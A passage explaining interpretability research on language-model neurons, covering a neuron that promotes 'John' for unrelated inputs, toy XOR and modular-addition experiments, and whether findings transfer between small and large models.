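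Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron responds to two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the word "John" for both. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model forget a fact still usually required changing many neurons, so describing each neuron is only part of explaining how they work together.

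It is hard to predict from toy networks how these efforts will turn out. In the XOR experiments, larger networks had more explanations, but networks that learned more tasks had fewer. A language model is far larger and trained on far more tasks, so the experiments don't show which effect will be stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but think anyone who expects this should explain why.

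Success with modular addition is also hard to extrapolate to language models. With N = 59 there are only 3,481 possible inputs, and researchers can compare the weights with known trigonometric formulas. Nobody can list every input to a language model, and most of what it does has no known formula.

Conclusions about large models may not apply to small ones either. Cammarata recalls that in a 2023 study of a small language model with one layer, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. For a modern model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron responses, counting positive and negative ones separately, have one main function. Size alone may not explain the difference, because the tools improved between the two studies and the studies measured different things.
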